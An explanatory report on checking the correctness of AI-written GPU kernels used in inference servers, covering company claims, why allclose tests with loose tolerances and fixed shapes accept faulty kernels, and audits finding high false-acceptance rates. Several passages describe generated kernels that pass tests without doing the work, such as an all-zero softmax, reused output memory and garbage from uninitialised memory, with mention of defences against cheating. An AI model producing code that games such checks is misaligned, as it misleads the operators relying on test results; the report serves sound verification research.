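# Correctness checks on AI-generated code merged into production infrastructure, with GPU kernels in inference servers as the main case

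## What are AI-generated kernels, and who runs them in production?

A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or similar chip and carries out one operation of an AI model, such as a matrix multiplication. Running a language model involves a long sequence of these operations, and kernels do nearly all of the arithmetic. Specialists used to write kernels by hand, but since about 2025 AI models have written a growing share. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both described kernel work that their models had done almost alone. In this report, a generated kernel is one that an AI model wrote wholly or mostly.

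Anyone who merges such code into a production system has to know whether it computes the right thing. Unlike a crash, which draws attention at once, wrong but plausible numbers from a kernel may go unnoticed because the model using them still produces fluent text. A wrong result that comes with no crash, error message or alert is called a silent error.

### Threads, blocks and barriers

A GPU gets its speed from running thousands of threads at once. A thread is a single sequence of instructions with its own small store of working values. All the threads of a kernel execute the same program, and each uses its own number to find its share of the data. The programmer groups the threads into blocks. Threads in the same block can exchange values quickly through a small shared memory, while threads in different blocks have to use the chip's slower main memory.

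Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a collection of 250 tasks for testing how well language models write kernels, includes a short model-written example that adds two lists of numbers using blocks of 256 threads. Each thread finds its position in the lists by multiplying its block's number by 256 and adding its own number within the block. It then adds the two entries at that position and stores the sum. For lists of 1,000 entries, the program launches four blocks, or 1,024 threads, which is 24 more than it needs. The code therefore checks that each thread's position lies inside the list before the thread continues. Without this check, the kernel would still be correct for lists whose length is a multiple of 256, but for 1,000 entries the last 24 threads would read and write memory past the end of the lists.

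Threads can add two lists together without cooperating, but they have to cooperate to sum a single list. Suppose eight threads each put a number into shared memory. In the first step, threads 0 to 3 each add the number four slots up to their own. In the second, threads 0 and 1 each add the number two slots up. In the third, thread 0 adds the number next to its own and has the total. This takes three steps instead of seven additions in a row. But in the second step thread 0 needs the partial sum that thread 2 produced in the first, and threads do not all run at the same pace. The programmer therefore puts a barrier between the steps, a point that no thread in the block may pass until all of them have reached it.

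If the barrier is missing, the kernel has a data race, meaning two threads access the same memory without an enforced order and at least one of them writes to it. Depending on timing, thread 0 may then read an old number, so the same faulty kernel can give the right total on one run and a wrong one on the next.

### Why correct kernels disagree

Splitting a sum among threads changes the order of the additions, and on a computer the order matters. Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of handling fractions and large numbers, keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 16-bit format, whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 exist only in steps of two, so 2,049 has to go to a neighbour, and the rounding rule sends it down. Hence:

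(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

Kernel writers keep running sums in a wider number format, which makes the discrepancies smaller but doesn't remove them. Two kernels can both be correct by any sensible standard and still produce outputs that differ in the last digits because one uses 256 threads per block and the other 512.

Testers therefore cannot require identical output. They usually compare the kernel's output with that of a reference, a trusted and usually slower implementation that defines the right answer, and accept differences up to some tolerance. In KernelBench, the reference is ordinary code in PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library. The benchmark runs each generated kernel on five sets of random inputs, all of the same shape (array dimensions), and counts it as correct if all five outputs match the reference within an absolute and relative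 tolerance of 0.01. KernelBench itself describes that tolerance as generous, and it uses only five sets of inputs to keep the evaluation fast. Testing on a few random inputs of one shape is the standard check for generated kernels.

### One request through an inference server

An inference server is software that runs a trained model and answers users' requests. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source servers, and the large AI companies also run their own.

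When a user types "The capital of France is", the service first assigns the request to a machine. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two stages of routing. Global routing depends on geography, free capacity and chip type, while routing within each cluster depends on load, text length and what the machines already hold in their caches. The server then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and batches the request with other users' requests, because a GPU works most efficiently when it processes many at once.

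Then the model runs. In a first phase, prefill, it processes all the new tokens of the prompt together and stores intermediate results for each of them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. In the second phase, decode, it produces the answer token by token, reading the cache and extending it each time. Every new token normally takes one forward pass, the computation that leads from the input to a probability for each possible next token. In this example "Paris" should come out near the top. As Engineering Leadership's *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale* puts the arithmetic, an answer of 100 tokens needs about 100 passes. (Speculative decoding lowers the count: a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass.)

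Kernels carry out the computation in each pass. The numbers that represent a token go through the model's layers in order. In each layer, one kernel rescales them, others multiply them by the model's learned weights, and an attention kernel combines them with cached data about earlier tokens. At the end, a softmax kernel can turn the final scores into probabilities. For example, if a model has 60 layers and runs ten kernels per layer, one pass takes 600 kernel runs and an answer of 100 tokens takes about 60,000.

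A single faulty kernel can affect many outputs, because the same code may run in every layer, for every user in the batch, on every machine with that type of chip, and for every model that calls it. OpenAI, for example, says it has a billion active users. Errors can also spread through later computation. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, a wrong value in the KV cache is read again at each later token, and a wrongly chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model continues. Servers even keep the cached results for prompt openings that recur, so a bad value can remain in use after the request that produced it has ended.

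Servers often hold several kernels for the same operation and choose among them by chip, number format and array size, so a fault in one kernel might affect only very long prompts or only one generation of hardware. Such a fault affects fewer users, which also makes it harder to notice.

### From proposal to release

A kernel reaches the server by the same path as other software. Someone proposes a change to the shared code, and continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests it. One or more reviewers read the change and ask for corrections. If they approve, they or the author merge it into the shared code, which all later versions are built from. Release is a separate step, in which the operator builds a new version and installs it, often on a few machines before the rest. Any check that a change must pass on this path is called a gate. After merging, a new kernel can stay switched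 off, or run on only one type of chip, until someone enables it more widely.

Generated kernels go through an additional loop before the path begins. The model writes a candidate, runs it, measures its speed and revises it, perhaps hundreds of times, and a correctness test inside the loop decides which candidates survive. A weakness in that test does more harm than one in a final test because, besides letting a faulty kernel through, it can steer the search towards faulty kernels if they are faster.

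### Why companies want generated kernels

Good kernels take a long time to write, and few people can write them. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a researcher whose new attention design should be 30% more efficient. The prototype runs five times slower than ordinary attention, whose kernels have been tuned for years. The researcher then spends weeks working on kernels to find out whether the idea was any good.

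Better kernels can bring large gains. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. Several models wrote kernels that skip building the diagonal matrix and scale each row of the other one, which gives the same result. These kernels ran more than 12 times faster than PyTorch. In another task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got a speed-up of about three times by fusing four operations into one kernel, so the chip no longer had to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. These are the best cases, and most of the correct kernels in that early evaluation brought little speed-up. The lab also noticed that the more aggressively a model optimizes a kernel, the more chances it has to make a mistake, which is still a problem in the field.

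Even modest gains matter in a large service because they apply to every request. Kernels tuned for one maker's chip run badly or not at all on another's, and AI companies use chips from several makers. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, lists AMD, AWS, Broadcom, Cerebras, Nvidia and Microsoft among the suppliers of the company's computing power. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported that Anthropic runs its own inference engine and only custom kernels on Amazon's Trainium chips. New models also create work. "Supporting each new model family still requires new kernels", OpenAI wrote in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), a report on the first chip of its own. With several kinds of chip and a new model every few months, there are too few people who can write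 kernels to meet the demand.

In the summer of 2025, AI models could not write kernels as well as those people. That August, AMD researchers published GEAK, an AI agent for the task. According to the chronology in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, the agent got 19 of 30 kernels right when compared with expert-written ones, and its kernels ran on average at 0.92 times the speed of the experts' kernels.

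### OpenAI's production kernels

The clearest public statement that generated kernels serve users came from OpenAI on 29 July 2026. The company wrote that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the coding tool Codex, "autonomously rewrote and optimized our production kernels". OpenAI attributed this success partly to training the model to write and improve kernels in Triton and Gluon, two open-source GPU programming languages that the company maintains. The model also searched the forward pass for work that the server could do in advance, do in parallel or skip.

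These efforts, together with what OpenAI called "broader kernel advancements" by the same model, cut end-to-end serving costs by 20%. OpenAI did not say how much of that saving came from the rewritten kernels. (Engineering Leadership, whose author got the details from OpenAI's staff, repeats the 20% figure without mentioning the broader work, which makes the rewrite look more effective than OpenAI's wording supports.) The post separately reports other gains, including a rise of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency after the model redesigned the small draft model used in speculative decoding.

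The post has one sentence on correctness, which says that OpenAI had "heavily invested in verification tooling" to help validate the kernels GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, and names one such tool, the open-source floating-point sanitizer FpSan. The post also describes a loop in which engineers measure production behaviour, make changes and verify that these improve the whole system, but that passage is about efficiency. It does not state which tests a kernel had to pass, how many kernels the model rewrote, how many candidates failed, or whether a person read the code before it went into service. The word "autonomously" refers only to how the kernels were written, so it is unclear who approved the merge.

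The results for Jalapeño, OpenAI's in-house chip, came four weeks later. OpenAI's team used Codex with a model it called GPT-Astra to bring three open-weight models that were not in the chip's original production plan to high performance within two months. For selected parts of one of them, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' earlier code. None of this was serving users yet, though OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026.

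*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article based on a visit to OpenAI's laboratory, describes how the kernels are written. Some run to about 3,000 lines, and OpenAI backs them with correctness checks and a custom sanitizer, a tool that watches a running program for forbidden behaviour. People were closely involved in the early kernels. Later the work shifted to a scaled-up internal version of Codex, which wrote the kernels for the special form of attention in DeepSeek's models without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. The visitors also confirmed that the models running on the chip scored on a par with Nvidia hardware on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. This is decent evidence against gross errors, but GSM8k questions are only a few sentences long, so a kernel that failed only on long inputs would not change the score.

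In November 2026, OpenAI described circuit designs that its models had rewritten for AMD and for its own chip. It said the model used tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, to verify that each rewrite preserved the circuit's behaviour. OpenAI has made no comparable statement about each rewritten kernel.

### Anthropic, Google and others

Anthropic's strongest claim dates from November 2026, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had got Claude running on AMD's MI355X chips in three days, with "basically no human intervention", and had ported or written almost all of the kernels, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic estimated that the same job would once have taken six to 12 months. A footnote on the slide limits the claim to prompt processing (prefill) for one model "at a useful level of performance".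 Anthropic has not said whether the three days included decode, or how fast the model ran compared with Nvidia's chips. In its prospectus, Anthropic is more cautious, crediting engineering teams that use Claude and giving no number of days. The statements that Tom's Hardware collected don't explain how anyone checked the kernels, or whether the kernels were being used to answer customers' requests.

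Google has reported on its use of AI-generated kernels for longer, but with less detail about serving. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by repeated variation and selection, had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. This sped up an important kernel of the Gemini models by 23% and shortened their training by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system "a core component of our infrastructure" and gives examples from chip design and databases, but no figures on kernels. Since July 2026 Google has offered the tool for sale to all its cloud customers, who supply a baseline program and goals for it to improve on (Beyer, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, 2026). AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Tamindir's *Google,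 Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, a Turkish news report on Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. In September 2026, 11.9% of code changes went through with very little human involvement, and the rest still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google has not published the same split for kernels, and it could be quite different.

The practice extends beyond these three companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that the company uses "a ton of AI" to create its kernels. AMD's head of AI, Vamsi Boppana, said in July that some generated kernels were better than the most carefully hand-tuned ones. Meta has its own generator, KernelEvolve, and the research project FlashInfer-Bench provides a way to add generated kernels to open-source inference servers.

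Nearly all of this information comes from companies with something to sell, and they mostly report speed, cost and time saved. As of early December 2026, none of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has published how many generated kernels it has in service, what share of its computing runs through them, or how many it has withdrawn as faulty. There is also no public count of the errors that checks caught before release, which one would need to guess how many they missed. Outsiders who want to know how often faulty kernels get through have to look at benchmarks, where researchers can inspect the code and rerun the tests, and at open-source servers, whose developers discuss their bugs in public.

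## How can a wrong kernel pass the standard correctness test?

The standard test compares the outputs of the generated kernel and the reference number by number. Let x be a number in the kernel's output and y the number at the same position in the reference's output. The kernel passes if every such pair satisfies

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|

PyTorch's allclose function compares the kernel's output with a reference value and allows for some error. The absolute tolerance, atol, sets a fixed allowance, and the relative tolerance, rtol, adds one that grows with the size of the reference value. At KernelBench's original setting of 0.01 for both, the kernel may be off by 1.01 where the right answer is 100, and by 0.02 where it is 1. Where the right answer is 0.001, the kernel may be off by 0.01001, about ten times the answer.

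Later versions of KernelBench, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's benchmark, set the tolerance by number format. Both atol and rtol are 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers (fp32) and 0.01 for the two common 16-bit formats (fp16 and bf16), as quoted in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026). The copy of KernelBench that the UK government distributes still uses five inputs by default.

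The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab had a reason besides speed for testing on only five random inputs. It ran 100 generated kernels on five inputs and on 100. Fifty kernels matched the reference every time, 19 returned wrong values every time, four returned arrays of the wrong shape, and 27 failed to compile or run. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, so the additional inputs changed no verdict. But all the inputs for a task had the same shape and came from the same distribution. The experiment shows that more inputs of the same kind add little, but it didn't test how the fifty kernels that passed would do on inputs with other shapes or distributions.

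*Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposed language for specifying kernels, lists twelve classes of requirement, including the precision of running totals, the order of additions, behaviour across shapes and the treatment of non-finite values (infinities and NaN, "not a number"). A test that uses one input shape and one kind of random number exercises only a few of these classes.

### Untested shapes

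Block sizes are fixed and often powers of two, so real arrays rarely fill the last block. The kernel must either skip the empty slots, as in the list-adding example, or fill them with a value that doesn't change the result, such as 0 for a sum or −∞ for a softmax.

A softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For the scores 1, 2 and 3, the powers are 2.718, 7.389 and 20.086, the total is 30.193, and the outputs are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. If a kernel loads these scores into a block of four and fills the empty slot with 0, that slot adds e⁰ = 1 to the total. The total rises to 31.193 and the outputs fall to 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644. They sum to only 0.968 because the other 0.032 went to the empty slot. Filling the slot with −∞ would have added nothing to the total.

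When the same kernel is given four scores, there is no empty slot, so every output is right. On the row of three, even KernelBench's original tolerance would have exposed the bug, because the last output is off by 0.021 and the formula allows 0.017. The tester only had to choose a length that leaves part of a block empty, but benchmark authors tend to choose round numbers. For example, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) point out in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that KernelBench's first task tests matrix multiplication only on square matrices of size 4,096, which is a power of two.

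Martínez and Sorensen, both of Microsoft Research, also print a textbook matrix multiplication whose correctness depends on the shape in another way. Each thread computes one entry of the output, and the program launches as many blocks of 1,024 threads as fit into the number of entries, rounding down. For a 4,096 × 4,096 output, the blocks cover every entry. For a 100 × 100 output, the program launches nine blocks, or 9,216 threads, and never computes the last 784 of the 10,000 entries. Such code is fine if every caller knows that the number of entries must be a multiple of 1,024. In an inference server, though, array shapes change with the number of tokens in each batch.

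Testing an awkward shape doesn't guarantee catching the error either. For example, a softmax kernel might process a row of 1,000 standard normal numbers in a block of 1,024 and wrongly fill the 24 empty slots with 0. Each of those slots adds 1 to the sum of exponentials, because e^0 is 1. The sum should be about 1,650, so the extra 24 makes every output about 1.4% too small. The kernel still passes under the original tolerance of 0.01 plus 1%, because no softmax output exceeds 1 and a 1.4% error in such a value is always within that tolerance.

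### Narrow input values

KernelBench draws most of its inputs from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all numbers drawn from this distribution lie between −4 and 4.

A missing square root in RMSNorm is hard to detect with standard normal inputs. RMSNorm rescales a row of numbers by dividing it by its root mean square, so a kernel that omits the square root divides by the mean square instead. For standard normal numbers, both are close to 1. In a row of 100,000 numbers they typically differ by about 0.2%, well within a relative tolerance of 1%. If the same inputs are multiplied by ten, the kernel divides by about 100 instead of about 10, so every output is about ten times too small.

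Overflow bugs also appear only on large inputs. Careful softmax code subtracts the largest score from every score before computing powers of e, which keeps the powers at 1 or below without changing the result. A kernel that omits this step works on scores between −4 and 4. On a score of 89, the power of e exceeds the largest number fp32 can hold and becomes infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. In fp16, a score of 12 is enough to cause the same failure.

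Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which announces a revised version of the benchmark, says that testing only on standard normal inputs can miss numerical bugs. The revision adds a function that draws inputs from several distributions, including heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones, but tasks still use the normal distribution unless users turn the function on.

Some tasks even compute something that hardly depends on the input. The outputs of a softmax always sum to 1, so their mean is 1 divided by the number of outputs, whatever the scores were. A softmax that uses the wrong scores or skips half the work still gives the same mean, as long as its outputs sum to 1. METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI models, filtered KernelBench for such problems before using it and removed 45 of the 250 tasks (*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, 2025). The KernelBench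 team later repaired many of the tasks that METR had criticised, including pipelines where a softmax came after an average and therefore always returned 1.

### A tolerance wider than the answer

The formula includes a fixed allowance because a purely relative test would reject correct kernels when the right answer is near zero, where a tiny rounding difference can be enormous in proportion to it. Agarwal and colleagues encountered this problem when three correct convolutions appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. But where all the right answers are small, the fixed allowance can exceed them.

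KernelBench's softmax task is an extreme case, because a kernel that returns only zeros passes. The task's input has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers each. The outputs in a row sum to 1, so the average output is about 0.0000025. The largest correct output that Agarwal and colleagues found was 0.00000402, so that is also the largest error from returning zero everywhere. Even the stricter tolerance of 0.0001 is about 25 times as large.

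Martínez and Sorensen prove that a tensor (array) of zeros passes this softmax task on every possible input, not just on some random draws. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each power of e lies between 1 and e. The powers in a row of N numbers therefore add up to at least N, and no output can exceed e/N, which is about 0.000007 for N = 393,216. The proof also shows that shorter rows or larger input values would repair the task. KernelBench v0.1 had instead enlarged the arrays in many tasks, because very short runs are hard to time. For a softmax, longer rows make the outputs smaller and the correctness test weaker.

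Such a loose tolerance also lets ordinary bugs through. Martínez and Sorensen submitted three faulty softmax kernels to KernelBench, and all three passed. One lacked a barrier, one skipped half of the output positions, and one stored every value one position too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, the last two had errors of up to 0.00077 and 0.00065, which would have failed the 0.0001 tolerance.

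Agarwal and colleagues found two more among kernels that models had written for their study. One applied the softmax separately to pieces of 1,024 numbers instead of to whole rows, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. Its outputs averaged about 0.001, some 400 times too large, but it passed because the study used bf16, for which the tolerance is 0.01. Its speed-up was 1.74 times, and for two days the researchers considered it their best result. The second kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output. The researchers noticed it because its recorded speed-up, 283 times, was physically impossible, and a kernel twice as fast as PyTorch would not have given them that reason to look.

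Agarwal and colleagues examined 60 single-operation tasks. A tensor of zeros passes four of them at the 16-bit tolerance and two at the 32-bit tolerance. In February 2025, METR had already removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01 because a tensor of zeros could pass them.

### Uninitialised memory at 104 times the speed

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes how a start-up's kernel-writing agent got a similar result by accident. The task combined a matrix multiplication, dropout (which randomly zeroes numbers during training) and a softmax, and the agent put all three into one kernel for AMD's MI300X chip. KernelBench measured a speed-up of 104.89 times over PyTorch.

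The kernel used more shared memory than the 65,536 bytes an MI300X allows each block. The agent's main array, which held 16,384 four-byte numbers, filled that limit exactly. Two small arrays for the softmax, of 128 bytes each, brought the total to 65,792 bytes, 256 over the limit. AMD's software at the time, ROCm 6, launched the kernel anyway. According to Wafer, reads and writes to the small arrays then went to uninitialised memory, which holds whatever an earlier program left there, and the kernel returned garbage.

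The kernel's garbage output passed an allclose test with a tolerance of 0.001. With 16,384 outputs per row, the right answers are around 0.00006, so any roughly even spread of small numbers was close enough. Wafer's engineers became suspicious because the measured time was only 0.02 milliseconds. To finish the matrix multiplication alone in that time, the chip would have needed to perform about 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, far beyond its peak. The kernel also passed the engineers' existing defences against cheating. It crashed immediately on ROCm 7, the next version of AMD's software, because that version checks the memory request before it starts a kernel.

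Wafer then added a check that doesn't depend on the software version. It runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires the outputs to match to the last bit. Leftover memory contents change between runs, so the faulty kernel fails. The check works where allclose did not because it needs no reference or tolerance. It can miss a kernel that reads the same leftovers every time, so Wafer also clears PyTorch's store of freed memory between runs.

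### Why testers don't simply tighten the tolerance

A tight tolerance rejects correct kernels. Martínez and Sorensen gave KernelBench the textbook matrix multiplication mentioned above as a solution to a matrix-vector task in which each output is a sum of about a million products. It failed because its output differed from the reference by as much as 53.5. The kernel adds the products from left to right, and PyTorch adds them in a different order. When the researchers changed only the method of addition, to Kahan summation, which keeps track of the rounding error, the largest difference fell to about 0.03. They note that nobody can say in advance which of the two original results was more accurate.

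Number formats can also change the test result. Five generated matrix multiplications in Triton failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 but passed at 0.001. By default, Triton on recent Nvidia chips rounds fp32 inputs to TF32, a faster format that keeps 10 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23. With full precision switched on and no other change, all five passed at 0.0001. Whether the original kernels were wrong depends on how much precision the task requires, which KernelBench's tasks don't specify.

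A tolerance of 0.0001 accepts a softmax that returns all zeros and rejects a correct matrix multiplication. The size of ordinary rounding errors depends on the operation. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, allow a reordered sum of N terms an error of roughly 4ε√N times the size of the values, where ε is the relative precision of the number format. For fp32 values around 1, this is about 0.000005 for a hundred terms and 0.0005 for a million. A fixed absolute tolerance of 0.0001 is therefore about 20 times too loose for the short sum and, for results near zero, about five times too strict for the long one.

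Sarkar (2026) observes in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* that people copy tolerances from one test to the next and rarely revisit them. Sarkar used 8,076 test results from cloud GPUs to calculate the absolute tolerance that each kernel's correct version would justify. The largest gap was for an fp16 attention kernel, whose hand-picked tolerance was 2,184 times wider than necessary.

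### Low-precision running totals

Multiplying two matrices means adding up long lists of products. For 16-bit matrices, PyTorch normally keeps the running totals in a wider format than the inputs. A generated kernel may fail to do this, for example because it gives the total the same format as the input, which is an easy mistake to make. The standard test uses one format per task. If that format is fp32, the total is also in fp32 and the kernel is correct. The fault appears only when someone runs the same kernel on 16-bit data, as inference servers commonly do.

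A kernel that averages 4,096 numbers can return the wrong average if it keeps its total in fp16. If all the numbers are 1, the total stops growing at 2,048 because of the rounding shown earlier. The kernel then divides 2,048 by 4,096 and returns 0.5 instead of 1.

Even a test in fp16 can miss a kernel that keeps its total in fp16. Standard normal inputs are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel, and the total mostly stays within a few dozen of zero, where fp16 numbers lie close together. The rounding errors therefore stay small, and dividing by 4,096 shrinks them to well below 0.01. Values that all have the same sign, such as squares or softmax outputs, don't cancel. Shah and Shrestha test for the fault directly by giving a kernel fp16 numbers and checking that it still keeps an fp32 total. In their calibration, a kernel with an fp16 total crossed the threshold when the sums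 had 2,048 or more terms.

### Swallowed non-finite values

A NaN usually means that something has already gone wrong, such as an earlier kernel dividing zero by zero. Most arithmetic on a NaN, including any sum or product, gives another NaN, so the fault reaches the model's output, where someone can notice it. A kernel hides the fault if it returns an ordinary number in place of the NaN.

A harmless-looking line of code can make a kernel wrong in a way the test misses. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. A programmer might write it as "if x is greater than 0, return x; otherwise return 0". If x is NaN, the comparison is false and this code returns 0, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. The test doesn't catch the difference because its inputs are random normal numbers, which never include a NaN. If one did appear, the allclose comparison would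 reject the kernel, since a NaN on one side can't satisfy the inequality.

Shah and Shrestha place NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input and require the kernel's non-finite outputs to match the reference's exactly, in position and in sign. Kernels in their audit of already accepted code broke this requirement more often than any other. Shah and Shrestha argue that each of these kernels is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module, so the module's behaviour defines what is correct, even though the kernel's developer may never have meant it to handle such inputs. This argument is convincing for a server, because an operator can set an alarm for NaNs in the output, but no alarm will go off if the kernel outputs a zero where the reference outputs a NaN.

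A kernel can also return a NaN where the reference is finite. One RMSNorm kernel in the audit did this when its input contained the number one million, yet it had passed the standard test at both of KernelBench's tolerances. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts a NaN or an infinity as a failure wherever the reference is finite, so its check would catch this RMSNorm on such an input. It leaves the comparison unresolved where the reference is non-finite, so it would miss a ReLU that turns NaNs into finite numbers.

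### Reused output memory

A kernel can save time by writing every result to the same memory instead of allocating new memory on each call. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix multiplication kernel that did this, with a recorded speed-up of 4.04 times. The standard test compares each output with the reference before it calls the kernel again, so every comparison succeeds. But a model often needs an earlier result later on, for instance to add a layer's input to its output. If the kernel has run again by then, it has overwritten that result. A tighter tolerance would not catch the error, because every number is correct when the test compares it.

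A wrong kernel can also pass because its output array reuses memory that already holds the right answer. PyTorch keeps freed GPU memory for reuse, and its function torch.empty returns that memory without clearing it. If the test runs the reference first and then frees its output, a kernel that allocates an array of the same size may receive the same memory, with the correct numbers still in it. Any position the kernel doesn't write then looks right. METR removed one implausibly fast result that it believed had arisen this way.

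### Data races

A kernel with a data race can pass the standard test because its threads may run in a favourable order in all five runs, which use the same shape on an otherwise idle GPU. Timings differ on a busy server with changing batch sizes, so the threads may run in an order that gives a wrong result. The test also runs each input only once, so it doesn't check whether the kernel gives the same output for the same input.

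The softmax kernel without a barrier passed KernelBench, but this doesn't show how often timing alone hides a race. That task's tolerance was so wide that the kernel could have returned badly wrong sums and still passed. Repeating a run, as Wafer does, exposes a race only if the timing changes between runs. It can also reject acceptable kernels, because some add numbers in whatever order the threads finish, so their results differ in the last digits from run to run.

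### Nine planted bugs

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, June 2026) tested several of these blind spots in a controlled experiment on 24 kernels, some of them CPU stand-ins for GPU code. Fifteen were correct, and nine contained the kind of bug language models make when they transcribe a formula. Two softmax kernels mishandled the end of a row, one of them by filling empty slots with 0 instead of −∞. A matrix multiplication overwrote its running total instead of adding to it. The other six had a wrong or missing factor or a missing square root. All nine passed a standard test with one fixed shape.

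Sarkar then ran each kernel 30 times in fp32 and 30 times in fp16, about 1,440 runs in all, with shapes that varied from run to run. The possible lengths included awkward ones such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. The reference computed each answer in 64-bit arithmetic (fp64) and rounded it to the kernel's format, and each operation and format had its own absolute tolerance. This test caught all nine faulty kernels and cleared all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added a correct and a faulty version of a faster attention kernel, the test caught all ten faulty kernels and cleared all 16 correct ones on each of five types of Nvidia GPU.

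Sarkar divides the bugs into two classes. Magnitude-uniform bugs, such as a missing factor, distort the output at nearly every shape, and a tighter tolerance is the remedy. Shape-dependent bugs appear only at certain sizes, so catching them requires better-chosen inputs. The softmax with the wrong filler failed 13 of 30 randomly chosen cases. When Sarkar tested only regular shapes, it failed none of ten cases, and with only awkward shapes it failed six of ten. No tolerance would have caught the bug on the regular shapes, because the output there was correct.

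The result for magnitude-uniform bugs is harder to apply to KernelBench. One of the planted bugs drops a factor of 0.5 from GELU, another common operation, which doubles its output. For an input of 2, the kernel returns 3.91 instead of 1.95. KernelBench's original tolerance allows an error of only 0.03, so it would have rejected this kernel on ordinary inputs. Sarkar attributes the kernel's pass to the standard test's absolute tolerance being larger than the error, which requires either very small outputs or a much wider tolerance than KernelBench's.

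Sarkar also planted the bugs instead of collecting them from models' output. This made it certain which kernels were wrong and why, which is hard to establish for collected code. But the nine-out-of-nine result covers only bugs that Sarkar chose, so it can't be used to estimate how often models write such kernels or how many faulty ones a benchmark has accepted.

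## How often does the standard test accept faulty kernels?

By planting bugs, Sarkar showed that the standard test can miss faults, but not how often it misses models' own mistakes in the kernels they write. Measuring that requires rechecking accepted kernels more strictly. Several groups did this in 2026, and their figures range from 1.8% to 62.1%. They studied different kernels and used different definitions of a faulty kernel.

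### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha, of the company E3A Healthcare, published the most detailed of these checks in August 2026. They took their kernels from a public collection of 8,920 examples that the research project Dr. Kernel released for training models to write Triton code. Each example ends with a kernel meant to replace a PyTorch module. They kept the 3,134 whose modules contain matrix multiplication, attention, softmax, convolution, normalisation, a running total or a reduction such as a sum or maximum. They then removed 164 kernels without a recorded speed-up, 51 that take no floating-point input, and 281 that failed because of the compiler or the test environment, which left 2,638.

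The collection has no separate record of correctness, so Shah and Shrestha take a recorded speed-up to mean that Dr. Kernel's own pipeline had accepted the kernel. This is an imperfect sign, since 166 of the 2,638 kernels failed KernelBench's original test when Shah and Shrestha ran it. The 2,472 that passed are the better denominator for a rate of false acceptance.

Shah and Shrestha's own test covers twelve properties, taken from the classes in *Kernel Contracts*. The correct answers came from the PyTorch module that each kernel was meant to replace, run in fp32. If the module itself could not process an input, the failure did not count against the kernel. Two properties did not apply to this collection, because its kernels compute no gradients and come without data on how they use the chip's resources.

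| Property | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities appear in the output exactly where the reference has them | 868 | 34.2% |
| Right values on varied inputs, including zeros, millions, millionths and long arrays | 608 | 23.6% |
| Right values at other batch sizes, lengths and widths | 420 | 18.1% |
| An fp32 running total when the inputs are fp16 | 352 | 13.8% |
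| Differences from the order of additions stay within the expected rounding error | 351 | 13.7% |
| Right values in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Same treatment as the reference of subnormal numbers (the tiny values nearest zero) | 238 | 9.3% |
| Right values on an input built to expose a bad order of additions | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical output, to the last bit, in five repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |
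| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Correct gradients, which training needs | did not apply | – |
| Compiled kernel fits the chip's registers and memory | did not apply | – |

Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,639 (62.1%) failed at least one check or did not run. Of the 2,472 that had passed the standard test, 1,487 (60.2%) failed the audit. Only 14 kernels failed the standard test but passed the audit.

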